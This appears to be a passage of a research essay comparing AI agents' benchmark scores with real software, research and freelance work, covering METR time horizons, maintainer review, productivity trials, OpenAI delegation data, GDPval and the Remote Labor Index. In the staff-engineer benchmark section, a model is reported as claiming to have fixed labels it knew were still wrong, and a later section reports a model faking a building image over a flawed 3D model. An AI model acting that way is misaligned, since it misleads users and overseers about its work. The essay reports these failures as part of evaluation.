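METR bases its task lengths on people who are new to the task. Becker (2025), in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, a talk on METR's research, compares these people to skilled engineers in their first day or week at a job. Someone who already knows the code can be much faster. To measure the difference, Kwa and colleagues timed two groups on a handful of real issues from one of METR's own code repositories: the maintainers, who look after that code, and outside contractors. They also gave the issues to three AI models, including o1, and maintainers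 scored the results from 0 (wrong) to 1 (ready to merge into the project).

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a missing folder | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 0.88 |
| Change the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0 |
| One half of a two-part issue | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 0.85 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0 |

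The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and one of their solutions still needed changes before anyone could use it. Their times also predicted AI performance better than the maintainers' times did. For o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes, METR's curve would predict a success rate of about 33% on these four issues if the contractors' times measured their difficulty, and about 80% if the maintainers' times did. o1's average score was 43%.

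A two-hour task on METR's scale is therefore one that takes a capable newcomer two hours. If it depends on knowing the project, an experienced colleague might finish it in 7 to 24 minutes. A job that takes an employer's best engineer two hours may therefore be much harder than the two-hour tasks agents are reported to do.

These are only four comparisons, and three involved five-minute jobs, where the time spent finding one's way around the code matters most, so the advantage of knowing the code may shrink on longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues also timed contractors on six issues from SWE-bench Verified, whose labels estimate how long an engineer would need after a few hours with the code. The contractors averaged 33 minutes on four issues labeled under 15 minutes, which the researchers had counted as about 4 minutes each. But they took two to three hours on two issues labeled one to four hours,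 which is within the estimated range.

An agent that could work for long enough might also pick up the context on the job. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as an important horizon partly because new employees often start to become useful after about that long. However, the models of early 2025 had different difficulties with context than people did. Contractors got stuck on unfamiliar tools and statistical methods, but the models already had that knowledge. The models struggled to work within a real codebase, and none of their roughly 30 attempts to add the comments fully succeeded.

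### Passing the tests and passing review

Code can also pass automatic tests even when a project wouldn't accept it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared tests with human judgement on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per issue. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all the maintainers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its changes and judged none ready to merge.

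Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. None of the four was usable, but with so few changes, the true share of passing changes that are usable could still be as high as about half. All four were rejected with inadequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems, but only one had a fault in its main function. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each change, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on an issue.

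Missing context was probably not the main problem here. The projects' discussions are public, and METR judged that the issues required no private knowledge. One issue, for example, was a request for a function that cuts up text correctly when it contains emoji. This may be why the agent's 38% was close to what one would expect from its one-hour horizon, even though the task times came from maintainers rather than newcomers.

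In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed code changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's issues, and 47 changes by human developers that the projects had merged in the past. Of the AI-written changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

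The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, which shows how much reviewers' opinions differ. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a score of 100% means doing as well as the human changes. The models' changes passed the automated tests about 56% of the time, but their adjusted acceptance rate was about 32%, which is 24 points lower. Without the adjustment, the difference is 35 points. According to METR, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed.

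METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty in the adjustment. With only 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate for such work could be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 18 and 30 points. Even so, some gap almost certainly exists.

Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. METR stresses that the agents had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after getting comments. The human changes in the comparison had already been revised and accepted by the projects. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects better instructions to solve many of the problems.

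At a firm where a senior engineer comments on each change, probably more than 32% of the changes would end up in the product. But the engineer's time adds to the cost, and an AI founder working alone might have no one to tell it that its code will be hard to maintain.

Some newer benchmarks use maintainers' standards from the start. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 open-source developers worked on the benchmark's tasks, spending over 40 hours on each task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a project's maintainers write criteria for the task, including project conventions, and the grader combines these with hidden tests. Cognition sells its own coding agent, so it has an interest in how people measure such agents.

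### Helping people who already know the code

How much time AI saves a person depends on how quickly that person could have done the work alone. Suppose a task takes *t* minutes by hand, and handing it to an AI costs *c* minutes of explaining and checking. The AI succeeds with probability *p*, and after a failure the person does the task as usual. On average, using the AI saves time if

$$c + (1-p)\,t < t, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{c}{t}$$

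In METR's own repository, maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to review a solution, and contractors took 8. A maintainer who can fix an issue in 5 minutes therefore saves time only if the AI succeeds more than 70% of the time, even if she spends no time explaining the task. A contractor who needs 81 minutes to fix the same issue saves time if the AI succeeds more than 10% of the time.

This helps to explain a result from early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and for nearly all of them a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%,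 but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

Becker thinks unwritten knowledge was part of the reason for the slowdown. If an expert already knows the solution, explaining it to an AI can take longer than typing it. And if the AI does the first half of a job, the expert may have to work out what it did before starting the second half. He suggests developers might need AI output to be right 95% to 99% of the time before they could accept it without careful checking. The developers in the trial were unusually experienced, worked on very large projects, and mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026.

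METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. AI now seemed to reduce task time by 18% for the original developers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

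Holding back such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 4%, and one 20-hour task that AI shortens to two hours. AI cuts the total time by about half, but an experiment without the long task shows a saving of only 4%. For this reason, METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. The experiment had other problems too. METR had reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

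The forum post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to estimate how much this selection might matter. It estimated a speedup of 20%, compared with METR's overall 6%, but deliberately used assumptions that favoured a large effect.

People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents thought AI made their work 2 times as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. But the developers in the original trial also thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down. METR's staff, who know that result well, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

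### Acting like a staff engineer

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can work like staff engineers, the senior engineers at large software companies who decide what to build as well as how to build it. Engineers of that rank or above wrote 60 tasks, 38 of them in private code from three companies' products. The requests are as short and incomplete as real ones, such as making something faster or preparing for a security audit, so the agent has to find the necessary context in the code.

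Experts wrote a list of criteria for each task, and the agent never sees this list. Another model, GPT-6 Sol, inspects the agent's work and judges whether it meets each criterion. An attempt passes only if it meets all of the most important criteria, about six per task. More than half of these concern something other than whether the code works, such as whether the agent warned the user about a risk or truthfully reported what it checked.

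On the leaderboard of 13 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of its attempts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 50.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 46.1%. GPT-6 Astra passed 31.1%, and 13 of the 19 models passed less than 19%. Because there are so few tasks, scores near 50% have a margin of error of 7 to 13 points, so the order of the top three could easily be different.

Opus 5.5's failures show how an agent can program well and still do the wrong thing. A user of a charity app asked for a way to split donations between organisations. Opus built a new interface and database structure, and all 267 of its tests passed. But the app already had this feature, and Opus had come across the code for it. A staff engineer would have pointed this out and asked what the user needed. In another task, Opus repaired more of a fraud-detection dataset than Sonnet 5.5 did. Sonnet reported what it couldn't fix,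 but Opus failed because it claimed to have fixed the labels when it knew problems remained.

The context the agent needed for the donation task was already in the code, so giving it more documents might not have helped. It had to recognise that some of that information changed what it should do. A founder faces the same difficulty when a customer asks for a feature that wouldn't solve the customer's real problem.

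The best agent's pass rate of 52% may understate its ability. If an attempt has to meet six criteria, an agent with an independent 90% chance of meeting each one would pass only about 53% of the time. Similarly, if the grader wrongly failed 5% of the criteria that an attempt met, about a quarter of perfect attempts would fail. Heiner and colleagues don't report how often human staff engineers would pass, so the gap between agents and people is unknown.

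The test conditions also put the agents at a disadvantage. The engineers built every task around a failure by a leading model, so the set is harder than ordinary work. Nobody answers questions during an attempt, though a good engineer would often ask them. The researchers work for Surge AI, as do those who ran the office-work training experiment, and a benchmark that exposes weaknesses may help the company sell training data.

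### How large is the gap, and is it growing?

METR's maintainer review gives the best estimate of the level gap because it compares two ways of scoring the same work. On METR's time-horizon scale, a drop in success rate from 56% to 32% is equivalent to making the tasks about three times as long. If horizons double every four months, that is a delay of six or seven months. This conversion assumes that METR's usual slope of 0.6 applies to these issues. Letting agents revise their work would shorten the delay.

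How long a task takes a person also depends on how well they know the code. If the same threefold reduction applied to Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of 12 hours, it would have about an even chance of producing an acceptable change on a task that takes a newcomer four hours. Someone who knows the code might finish the same task in anywhere from about 13 minutes to three and a half hours, depending on whether the short issues in METR's repository or the longer SWE-bench issues are the better guide. On these rough figures, an agent with a horizon longer than a working day can still fail at a task that an experienced engineer would finish in a morning.

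The evidence that acceptance is improving more slowly than the automatic score is much weaker. In the maintainer review, acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available when they came out, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Acceptance rose more slowly than the automatic score in Sphinx and pytest, but seemed to rise faster in scikit-learn.

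A constant ratio between the two time horizons would produce about half of the 9.6-point difference. The share of changes that passed the tests rose from about 32% for the oldest model in the study to 66% for the newest, released about 15 months later. If the time horizon under the maintainers' standards were always a third of the horizon under the tests, the share they accepted would have risen from about 15% to 43%. That is about 5 points a year less than the increase in the test pass rate, even though both horizons would have doubled equally fast. The remaining 4 or 5 points are well within the margin of error.

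The staff-engineer benchmark suggests that judgement can also improve quickly. Fable 5.2's pass rate was 20 points higher than that of Fable 5.1, the previous version, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. However, tasks built around older models' failures tend to favour newer models.

Code quality may be one of the easier gaps to close. In the maintainer review, most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from better-written code, and developers can train models on criteria like those in FrontierCode. It is harder to write a general rule for recognising when a user has asked for the wrong thing, because the right response depends on the product and what its users need.

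## What do records of real software and research work show?

Benchmark designers choose tasks in advance, even when they take them from real projects. AI companies also have records of their own staff using agents for whatever work comes up that day. These requests can be vague, they often involve internal systems that no outsider has seen, and someone is waiting for the result. If benchmark gains carry over to work that needs more context, they should show up early at these companies, because the work is technical and the staff know the agents well.

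### How OpenAI counts successes

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents between January and July. OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long they would probably take a person, and an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded. The results include only tasks with a clear outcome, and the graph omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure.

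METR times people on most of its tasks, while OpenAI only estimates the human time. Leaving out unclear outcomes could also distort the success rates. If the classifier labels 30 of 100 outcomes unclear and 46% of the other 70 successful, the agent could have completed anywhere from 32 to 62 of the 100 tasks. It is easier to tell whether a program runs than whether a research plan was wise, so the tasks OpenAI left out probably needed more judgement than the ones it kept.

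In the September report, a task could count as a success even if the agent had help. Over six months, people had intervened in more than half of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, so a system can qualify even if it needs a lot of help.

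A November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that the success rate of agents working on their own rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI had updated its method by November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so the September and November figures don't form a single series.

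### Which tasks agents complete

The table shows how often agents completed different kinds of work without help between August and October. Some categories are broader than others and may overlap.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
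| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the rates for communication, analysis and research infrastructure. A Russian-language article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives the rates for technical questions and for building environments.

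In these figures, agents did better at communication and analysis than at most of the programming, which suggests that software isn't always AI's easiest work. However, the programming tasks may have been longer. On METR's curve, with its usual slope of 0.6, success falls from 69% to 43% if tasks take people 3.5 times as long. A fall from 79% to 25% would require tasks about 16 times as long, such as four hours of programming instead of a 15-minute check. The programming may also have been held to a stricter standard, because code that serves a model to millions of users has to work, while a status update can pass if it reads well.

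The result for technical questions suggests that agents can use a company's internal context when they have access to it. In its September report, OpenAI describes its agents as particularly good at fixing problems with internal research systems. Fewer researchers were coming to the sessions where other teams helped them with their experiments, and one team had stopped holding the sessions. An outside expert would have to learn OpenAI's systems before being much help in these sessions. The agents therefore presumably got what they needed from code, logs and documents, which a new startup mostly lacks.

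Agents had a much smaller part in deciding what to work on. When OpenAI sorted the agents' output by phase of research, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. In interviews for the November report, described in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), staff criticised the agents' research judgement. They attributed the ideas they named behind GPT-6 Astra to people, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key ideas for training GPT-6.2 Astra. People may overrate their own contributions, and a few interviews can't establish a trend, but these interviews are a reason not to assume that agents' weakness in judgement is permanent.

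### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

OpenAI's success rates look low next to benchmark results. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from these rates that benchmark-based forecasts are badly misleading. Google published a similar chart, covering a single period, when it released its model Gemini 4 Argon. Naam estimates that agents have an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes on OpenAI's internal tasks and nine minutes on Google's.

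Naam compares these figures with the horizons implied by the models' general capability scores, counting every five points on the ECI as one doubling. The implied horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its internal figure, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times its internal figure. He calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

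Part of the gap depends on an extrapolation, because nobody has measured an 80% horizon of nine hours. The latest METR measurement that Naam gives is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. With that figure, the gaps would be 15-fold and 27-fold. These are probably underestimates, because the models of late 2026 are stronger than Mythos Preview, but a large gap remains even without the extrapolation.

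A bigger uncertainty is whether the companies' estimates refer to newcomers or to people who already know the code. METR's task lengths are newcomers' times. On a few short jobs, Kwa and colleagues found that newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to a researcher who already knows the code, a 16-minute task could take a newcomer between 80 minutes and almost five hours. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to about 2- to 7-fold.

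Naam allows for a tenfold difference between experts and newcomers, but notes that the gaps are larger. Correcting for that difference would still leave gaps of about threefold and fourfold. A stricter standard of success could account for most of what remains, since having maintainers rather than automatic tests judge the code had about the same effect as tripling the length of the tasks. But OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human" would take. If OpenAI meant a newcomer, the tenfold correction doesn't apply, and the whole 33-fold gap needs another explanation.

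Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The adjustment makes sense for requests that nobody could have fulfilled, because those failures aren't evidence about AI. But an experienced colleague can often work out what an unclear request means, and a founder has to do so with customers all the time, so excluding those requests would hide a real weakness.

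### Is the gap growing?

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, rates of progress differ even within technical work.

OpenAI's published success rates offer a rough check. The midpoints of the two bands, on a logarithmic scale, are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. Fitting METR's curve to the two success rates in each month gives these horizons:

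| Reliability | March | October | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 80% figures are less reliable, because they extrapolate to tasks far shorter than those in either band. The October figure matches Naam's only by coincidence, because only his includes an adjustment. Still, the pattern fits his claim about slow growth at 80% reliability, though it also shows that the claim depends on the reliability level he chose. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only slightly slower than METR's software trend. The gap is also smaller at 50%, where Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models is 14 to 18 times OpenAI's internal figure, about half the gap that Naam reports.

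A change in what researchers delegate could explain why the 50% and 80% horizons grew at such different rates. Suppose some requests are impossible and agents follow METR's usual curve on the rest. If the impossible share rose from 5% to 15% over seven months, the 80% horizon would shrink by a factor of 3.6 and the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.3. The drop in the 80% horizon would cancel the growth from doubling every four months. Adjusting every month's results by the same amount would correct the level but not this distortion of the trend.

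Some evidence suggests that people give agents more ambitious tasks as the agents improve. OpenAI found that its researchers increasingly delegated longer and higher-level work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed Codex use, including by people outside OpenAI. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who had submitted at least one task estimated at more than eight hours of human work rose nearly tenfold. Some of these longer requests were probably also less clear.

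Researchers may also learn which tasks agents are good at and delegate more of them, which would make progress look faster than it is. If monitoring went from 30% to 60% of delegated tasks and the rest was code for running models, the overall success rate would rise from 41% to 57% even if the agents didn't improve. OpenAI warned that changes in delegation may account for some of the increase, according to EconoTimes. Sorting tasks by length doesn't remove the problem, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

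Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. According to The Rundown AI, this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Staff can't raise it just by being choosier about what they delegate, because it covers the company's research work and not only delegated tasks. However, Claude produced some of the ratings, and people may still supervise the tasks it leads.

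The commentator Richard Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, uses Naam's chart to answer a critic who argued that exponential growth in measures such as METR's and the ECI suggests very short AI timelines. OpenAI's data partly support both positions. Agents do much less on their own at OpenAI than benchmarks imply, but their success on tasks of several hours has risen at close to the benchmark pace. The evidence that agents perform worse in real work than on benchmarks is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they are improving more slowly there.

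### From code to finished software

Agents could complete many more tasks without producing many more products. OpenAI's agents went from half a workday to 5.7 workdays of running time per researcher per day, but this measures how much the company uses agents, not what it gets from them. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's internal capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since late 2024. The two indices use different benchmarks, and much of the extra agent time is too recent to have affected finished models. (METR found a clearer acceleration at Anthropic, which a later section discusses.)

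Publicly released software is a better test of the value of extra code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It combined their public activity with Microsoft's usage data to find when each developer started using three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that complete a task alone.

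The researchers matched each adopter with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. They didn't use developers from the same period because many people who appear not to use AI may be using it privately. Other changes between the two years could look like effects of AI, but the researchers could check for this with a test of new coding tools that don't use AI. They also found no difference in trends between the two groups before adoption.

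The table shows the combined effect of all three kinds of tool. A commit is a saved set of related changes, a pull request is a request for others to review changes and add them to a project, and a release is a packaged version for users.

| Measure | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
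| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose 180%, while projects rose 50% and releases 30%. Autocomplete alone had raised releases by 10%, so the effect on releases grew as the tools improved. Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink between commits and releases because people still have to do the later stages, such as reviewing code and launching the product.

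Another possible cause of some of the shrinkage is that AI can write more code than a job needs, as the original model did in the office-work training experiment. The drop from 17.3 times as many lines to 2.8 times as many commits therefore partly reflects more code per commit. But verbosity less obviously explains the drop from commits to releases.

### The limit that other work sets

If AI speeds up only one part of a job, the rest of the job limits the total gain. If coding takes a fraction *f* of the time to ship a product, and AI makes it *k* times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

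$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

If coding takes 30% of the time on a project and AI makes it instant, the whole project becomes 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as fast. A founder who would have needed 60 days of coding and 140 days of other work to reach a hundred paying customers still needs the 140 days. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, matching the increase in commits, the whole project becomes 1.24 times as fast. That is close to the observed increase in releases, although commits are only a rough measure of speed.

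The limit of 1.43 holds only while the other work stays the same. If AI also halved the time for everything else, shipping would be almost three times as fast. Once coding is nearly instant, further speedups depend mostly on how quickly AI improves at the remaining 70% of the work. Faster coding could also change that work. For example, a founder might show customers a working product instead of discussing a plan for weeks.

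Demirer and colleagues use a related model in which the output of one stage combines with human effort at the next. In a simplified version with equal weights, output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

*X* is the work arriving from the earlier stage, *H* is the human effort at the later stage, and σ measures how easily one can replace the other. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If *X* and *H* both start at 1, doubling *X* raises output by 21%, and even unlimited *X* raises it by only 26%. With coding at half the total time, the earlier formula would allow output to double, because developers could spend the hours saved from coding on the later stages. In this model, human effort at the later stage is fixed, so extra code mostly waits for review.

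Low release numbers are therefore weak evidence about what agents can do. An agent might write good changes that wait weeks for a reviewer. A startup run mainly by AI could skip much of that review and release more, but it would also release faulty code that reviewers would have caught.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at new apps on the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a software download site. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores, more mildly on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, hasn't risen on any of the four. A growing share of new apps never reaches even a modest audience.

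The additional apps might be poor, or good apps might need longer than three months to find users, and the researchers can't tell which. People also have limited time for apps, so total use could stay flat even if the new ones were better. The data leave out software that companies build for internal use or sell to other businesses, where a useful product might need only a few customers. But for founders selling to the public, AI seems so far to have helped much more with building apps than with getting people to use them.

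## How often can agents complete paid professional work outside software?

The best agents of 2026 succeeded at 3% to 85% of professional tasks, most of them outside software, depending on the benchmark. Differences between models explain only part of this range, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone scored 85% on one benchmark, 26% on another and 6% on a third. All three use assignments from working professionals.

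### Matching professionals on GDPval

In September 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 knowledge-work occupations, including compliance officers, estate agents and audio technicians. OpenAI counted an occupation as knowledge work if at least 60% of its tasks involve no physical labour. According to *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the tasks in the set take an expert seven hours on average, and the longest take weeks. Professionals wrote the tasks and produced their own solutions. To grade a model, other experts compare its solutions with the professionals' without knowing which is which.

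A model's score is the share of comparisons in which the grader rates its work at least as good as the professional's. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score slightly above 50%. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at launch, scored 47.6%. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December. LLM Reference's *GDPval* lists OpenAI's own April 2026 figure for GPT-5.5 as 84.9%. Models went from roughly matching the professionals to clearly outperforming them in about seven months.

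However, the tasks come with unusually complete instructions. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces one in which the model must draw a stage plan for a touring band. The prompt gives each musician's position, what each one wants to hear and through which kind of speaker, how to number the outputs, and what to leave out. A technician on a real tour would have to get most of this from the band. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* similarly noted that, in the first results, models did well when they were given the brief, the data and the formatting rules, and less well in occupations that involve working out what a client wants.

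Good formatting also seems to have helped the early models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that they lagged far behind people on plain-text tasks, but PDFs, spreadsheets and other file types made up more than 80% of the work. Experts grading a subset of the tasks agreed with each other only 71% of the time, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, so GPT-5.5 may have lost some comparisons because of a grader's taste rather than worse work.

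Artificial Analysis still tests new models on GDPval tasks, but it compares them with each other instead of with professionals. It gives each model an Elo rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often graders will prefer one model's work to the other's. Claude Opus 5.5 has a rating of 1866 and Opus 5, released two months earlier, has 1730, so graders should prefer the newer model's work about 69% of the time. Models are evidently still improving on these tasks, but the ratings don't show how they now compare with professionals.

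### Freelance projects

Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, which sells data to AI developers, created it together. Its 240 projects came from 358 freelancers on Upwork (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). Each project includes the brief, the necessary files and the work the freelancer delivered. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very long projects raise the average to 28.9 hours.

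Three trained evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the freelancer's. They vote on whether it fulfils the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, much higher than on GDPval, but agreement is easier to reach when most of the work is clearly unacceptable.

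At launch, the best agent, from the start-up Manus, automated 2.5% of the projects, or six. Futurism's *A New Paper Tested AI's Ability to Do Actually Online Freelance Work* puts its earnings at $1,810 out of a possible $143,991. That is 1.3% of the money, so the completed projects paid less than average. They included sound effects, logos, advertisements, written reports and data retrieval.

About 46% of the failed attempts were of amateur quality and 36% were incomplete, such as a video that ended too early. Some had corrupt files, or inconsistencies such as a house that changed shape between views. An attempt could fail in several ways. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, pointed out that agents have no long-term memory and can't pick up skills as they work. Those limitations don't obviously explain these failures, though, because each project is self-contained.

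By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had raised the best automation rate to 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. The evaluators had scored only 218 of Fable 5's projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If it had failed all the others, its rate would be 14.6%. Scale Labs lists Fable 5 at 15.8%. With so few projects, random variation alone could move the rate by about five points either way. The leaderboard has no model newer than Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, so agents could probably do better by November.

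Some of the increase came from better test conditions. At launch, agents had a budget of $30 per project and worked through either a command line or a graphical desktop. The 2026 agents could use both together, and had more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. But better conditions can't explain why Fable 5 did more than twice as well as GPT-5.5, since both models had them.

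### One model, three scores

Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, falls between the other two. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reports that more than 250 professionals in 55 industries contributed 1,490 assignments, such as preparing a legal filing or designing a part for manufacture. Most would take a person hours to weeks. An agent gets no credit unless the finished product is complete and correct. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, had the best result in June 2026.

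| Benchmark | Human time | How work passes | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours on average | An expert rates it at least as good as a professional's | 84.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam (June 2026) | Hours to weeks | Complete and correct | 26.2% |
| Remote Labor Index | 28.9 hours on average | At least as good as a professional's and acceptable to a client | 6.3% |

Success on Agents' Last Exam depended heavily on task difficulty. GPT-5.5 passed 8.6% of the hardest tasks, which require many steps over a long stretch of work. The average system passed 2.6% of them, and Claude Opus 4.7, working in Claude Code, passed none. Spending more on computing power didn't reliably help. One system used $630 worth and succeeded only 2.9% of the time.

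Task length probably explains some, but far from all, of the difference between results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects take people about four times as long on average as GDPval's tasks. On METR's curve, with its usual slope of 0.6, making tasks four times as long would reduce a success rate of 85% to about 62%, but GPT-5.5 scored 6% on the Remote Labor Index. The calculation is rough because it treats beating a professional in a comparison as equivalent to completing a task.

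The kind of work seems to matter more. Many of the freelance projects require 3D models, architectural drawings, video or animation, which people make by working visually in specialised programs. Agents are much worse at this visual work than at writing documents and code. Fable 5 designed a ring that was better than earlier models' attempts but still looked unprofessional up close. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the building, but its actual 3D model was flawed.

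The pass standards also differ. A GDPval grader can prefer a report with a small mistake if the professional's report is duller or less complete. But a client can't use a floor plan with walls in the wrong place, even if the rest looks good.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the contrast between the two benchmarks to the content and context of the tasks. Content is the better explanation, because both benchmarks give the agent a written brief and the files it needs. To measure how much missing context matters, we need tests where the agent has to find the information itself.

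### When the agent has to find the context

According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Artificial Analysis's AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks from simulated projects lasting several weeks, with the necessary facts scattered across thousands of messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. The best model, Fable 5, met all the criteria on only 3% of the tasks. Requiring a perfect result lowers that figure, but no model met even half of the criteria on 31 of the tasks.

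Weaker models often missed relevant files. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but overlooked details that become clear only from combining several sources. Such omissions are also hard for other people to notice, unlike a poorly drawn floor plan.

GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis launched on 2 November 2026, also requires agents to look for information. Under30CEO describes a finance task in which a fund buys roughly 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The agent has to find the facts it needs among about 2,000 files. SemiAnalysis designed the test partly in response to GDPval, which it argues supplies every necessary detail in its prompts.

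No agent scored above 12%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish account of the results, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 12%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Opus 5.5 cost an average of $51 per attempt, or about $430 per success, compared with about $150 per success for Gemini 4 Carbon. Someone would also have to check which attempts had succeeded.

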